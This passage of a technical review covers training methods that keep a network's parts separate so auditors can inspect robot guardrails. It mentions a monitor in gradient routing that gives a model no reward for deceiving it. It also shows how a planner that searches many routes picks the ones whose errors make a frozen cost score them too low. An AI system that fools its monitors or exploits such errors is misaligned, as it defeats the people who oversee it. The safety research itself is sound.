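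In experiments with stories in English and Spanish, less unlabelled Spanish leaked into the protected weights in larger models. The models had only 8 to 64 million weights, so it is uncertain whether the trend continues at much larger sizes.

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply gradient routing to models with 8 billion weights in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in fine-tuning. They freeze the original model and add two adapters, one of them removable. When an automatic monitor flags unwanted behaviour, only the removable adapter learns from that example, with double the usual gradient. The monitor doesn't affect the reward, so the model gets no extra reward for deceiving it.

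In the main test with the 8-billion-weight model, deleting the removable adapter reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly zero. Training both adapters on every example and then deleting the same one left the behaviour in about 22 per cent of cases. The routing therefore made deletion much more effective.

This is the most extensive evidence that designers can choose where a network learns something. But routing needs training examples that belong to one part of the network and not another. A world model and a guardrail cost must process the same situations, so labels on the situations can't separate them. Designers could still use routing inside the encoder, for example to keep information about workers in particular units, if they found a way to handle images that contain both workers and shelves.

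### Penalties on connections and shared information

Other methods penalise connections or shared information between groups of units. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, added a penalty based on the eigenvalues of the weight graph's normalised Laplacian:

L = L_task + 0.1 · (λ₂ + λ₃ + λ₄)

The second-smallest eigenvalue, λ₂, is zero when the graph splits into two unconnected pieces. In the six-unit network that prices ribbon and string, λ₂ is about 0.07. Removing the discount that connects the two products would lower λ₂ to zero but make the string prices wrong. The penalty therefore conflicts with the task when two functions need to exchange information.

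Filan and colleagues normalised the weights so that rescaling them couldn't make a network look more clusterable than it was. Computing eigenvalues for large networks takes a lot of computation, so they tested the penalty on ten small networks, each with three layers of 64 units, using images of digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels. The networks became more clusterable and lost little accuracy.

Another method takes less computation. It changes only the starting weights, and training then proceeds normally. With four groups, designers could halve every weight between groups and multiply every weight within a group by 2.5. About a quarter of the connections lie within groups, so the average weight size stays the same (¼ × 2.5 + ¾ × 0.5 = 1).

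Neither method gives the groups separate functions, and Golechha and colleagues' clusterable networks didn't become more specialised. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, came closer by including the units' activity in the penalty. For each connection, they add

W² · |h|ᵅ

where W is the connection's weight, h is the activity of the unit it comes from, and α is 1 or 2. They derived this from the error that noise would cause if more active units were also noisier. With α = 0, it becomes an ordinary penalty on large weights, which a rotation of the units leaves unchanged, so mixing two functions costs nothing extra.

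Their main test used a network with three layers of 32 units that had to compute four unrelated functions of four inputs. Noise that grew with activity produced four separate pathways, while constant noise didn't. Stronger noise separated the pathways more clearly but made the outputs less accurate. They also found that the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of separate parts in the task, which would be a serious obstacle for a robot.

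Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025), in *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, penalise the mutual information between two groups of units. To estimate it, they train a second network, T, to distinguish the two groups' activity at the same moment from activity paired at random:

I ≈ max over T of ( E_same[T] − log E_random[eᵀ] )

E is the average over each kind of pair. If the groups are independent, T can't distinguish the pairs and the estimate is zero. The main network learns its task while training lowers this estimate.

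They tested the method on small recurrent networks that had to remember two independent bits or separate two mixed chaotic signals. The networks performed well, and correlations in their activity showed clearly differentiated groups before the connections became modular. An auditor who examined only the weights during training could therefore miss a division that had already formed.

Both tasks have parts that can work independently, but a world model and a guardrail can't work independently of each other. If the world model predicts a worker in the robot's path, the guardrail should react, so their activity has to share information. Driving the mutual information between them to zero would produce a guardrail that doesn't respond to the world model's predictions.

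### Competition between groups

Designers can also make groups of units compete for each input. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, divide a layer into modules and let only the most active one pass on its output. They convert the modules' activity into probabilities q, then add this to the classification loss, with a weight of 0.1:

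L_route = average of H(q) − H(average of q)

H is entropy, which is highest when the probabilities are equal. The loss is low when each input strongly favours one module and different inputs favour different modules. With two modules and natural logarithms, it takes these values:

| Probabilities | L_route |
|---|---|
| Every input gives 0.5 to each module | 0 |
| Every input gives 0.9 to the same module | 0 |
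| Half the inputs give 0.9 to one module, half to the other | −0.37 |

On ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the divided classifiers scored within about one percentage point of an ordinary one. Related classes, such as breeds of dog, shared a module about three times as often as they would by chance. Rossigneux and Haroun also tried keeping all modules active during training and selecting one only afterwards. The modules still specialised, but they depended on one another and didn't work well alone. Specialised activity is therefore weak evidence that an auditor can examine a module by itself.

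Bazhenov, Grubas and Putkaradze (2026), in *The Neural Division of Labor*, assign the modules in advance, with one for each class. Their loss for each image is

L = log(total activity) − log(activity in the correct module)

If 8 of 10 units of activity are in the correct module, the loss is log(10/8), or about 0.22. One version also removes all connections between modules. On handwritten digits, it reached 98.15 per cent accuracy with about 40 per cent fewer weights than an undivided network, which reached 98.19 or 98.55 per cent (the paper gives both figures). On the harder CIFAR-10 images, accuracy was only about 66 per cent. The modules share the layers that first process the image, so an error there can affect all of them.

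### How far each method has been tested

Only the separately learned goal cost was part of a system with a world model, a cost and a planner:

| Method | What it separates | Largest test | World model, cost and planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal cost learned last | Cost from encoder and world model | Simulated navigation | Yes |
| Knowledge insulation | Backbone from action expert | Physical robots | No |
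| Gradient routing | Chosen knowledge or behaviour from the rest | Language model with 32 billion weights | No |
| Clusterability penalty | Groups of connected units | Three layers of 64 units | No |
| Penalty on weights and activity | Pathways for independent functions | Three layers of 32 units | No |
| Minimising mutual information | Activity of two groups of units | Small recurrent networks | No |
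| Competition | Groups that respond to different images | Image classifiers with 100 classes | No |

Destrade and colleagues' separate schedule for the encoder and world model also belongs in the first group. But the planners in both experiments only had to reach a goal, so neither experiment shows whether separate training would protect a guardrail.

### What freezing leaves unsolved

Freezing the encoder gives an auditor a stable interface. If a guardrail learns to recognise a worker from certain numbers in the latent state, later training of the planner's goal cost can't change what those numbers mean. Designers would still need something like labelled examples to connect the numbers to workers or distances. I-JEPA, for example, describes each image with 256 × 1,280 = 327,680 unlabelled numbers. If the encoder leaves out distant workers, later training can't add them while the encoder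 stays frozen.

A frozen cost can also be wrong. In DotWall, the original cost favoured positions behind the wall, and in one trial the planner kept the ball in the starting room until time ran out. Mylonas and Spyropoulos found the same fault when they computed the cost from real images of the ball, so errors in the world model's predictions couldn't explain it.

That fault covered much of the room and was easy to see on a map. Rare errors are harder to notice, but a search can still select a route because of one, as with the worker missing from one predicted route in the earlier example. With a frozen cost, this risk grows with the number of routes compared. Suppose the warehouse robot's planner compares one familiar route with many unfamiliar ones. The familiar route has a true cost of 6, which the frozen cost scores correctly. Every unfamiliar route has a true cost of 10, but the frozen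 cost adds an independent random error to each, with mean 0 and standard deviation 2.

An unfamiliar route beats the familiar one if its error is below −4. For errors that follow a bell curve, this happens to about 2.3 per cent of routes:

| Unfamiliar routes compared | Chance that the planner chooses one | Average lowest score among them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21% | 6.9 |
| 100 | 90% | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 3.5 |

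With 1,000 routes, the best score averages 3.5, but the true cost is still 10. Real errors are seldom independent because similar routes tend to get similar scores, so a search over 1,000 routes may have far fewer separate chances to find a mistake. But a planner that uses gradients can follow the derivative of the estimated cost towards actions whose true cost is underestimated, so it doesn't rely on finding them by luck.

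Designers can limit the search to routes that resemble the training data, or retrain the cost function on what happens when the robot follows the planner's choices. Mylonas and Spyropoulos used a version of the second method, in which each round of trips used the latest cost function and supplied examples for the next. They also learned from failed trips, but ranked the observations from those trips by latent distance from successful routes, so an error in the encoder could also distort the correction. Each round of retraining also produces a new cost function for an auditor to test.
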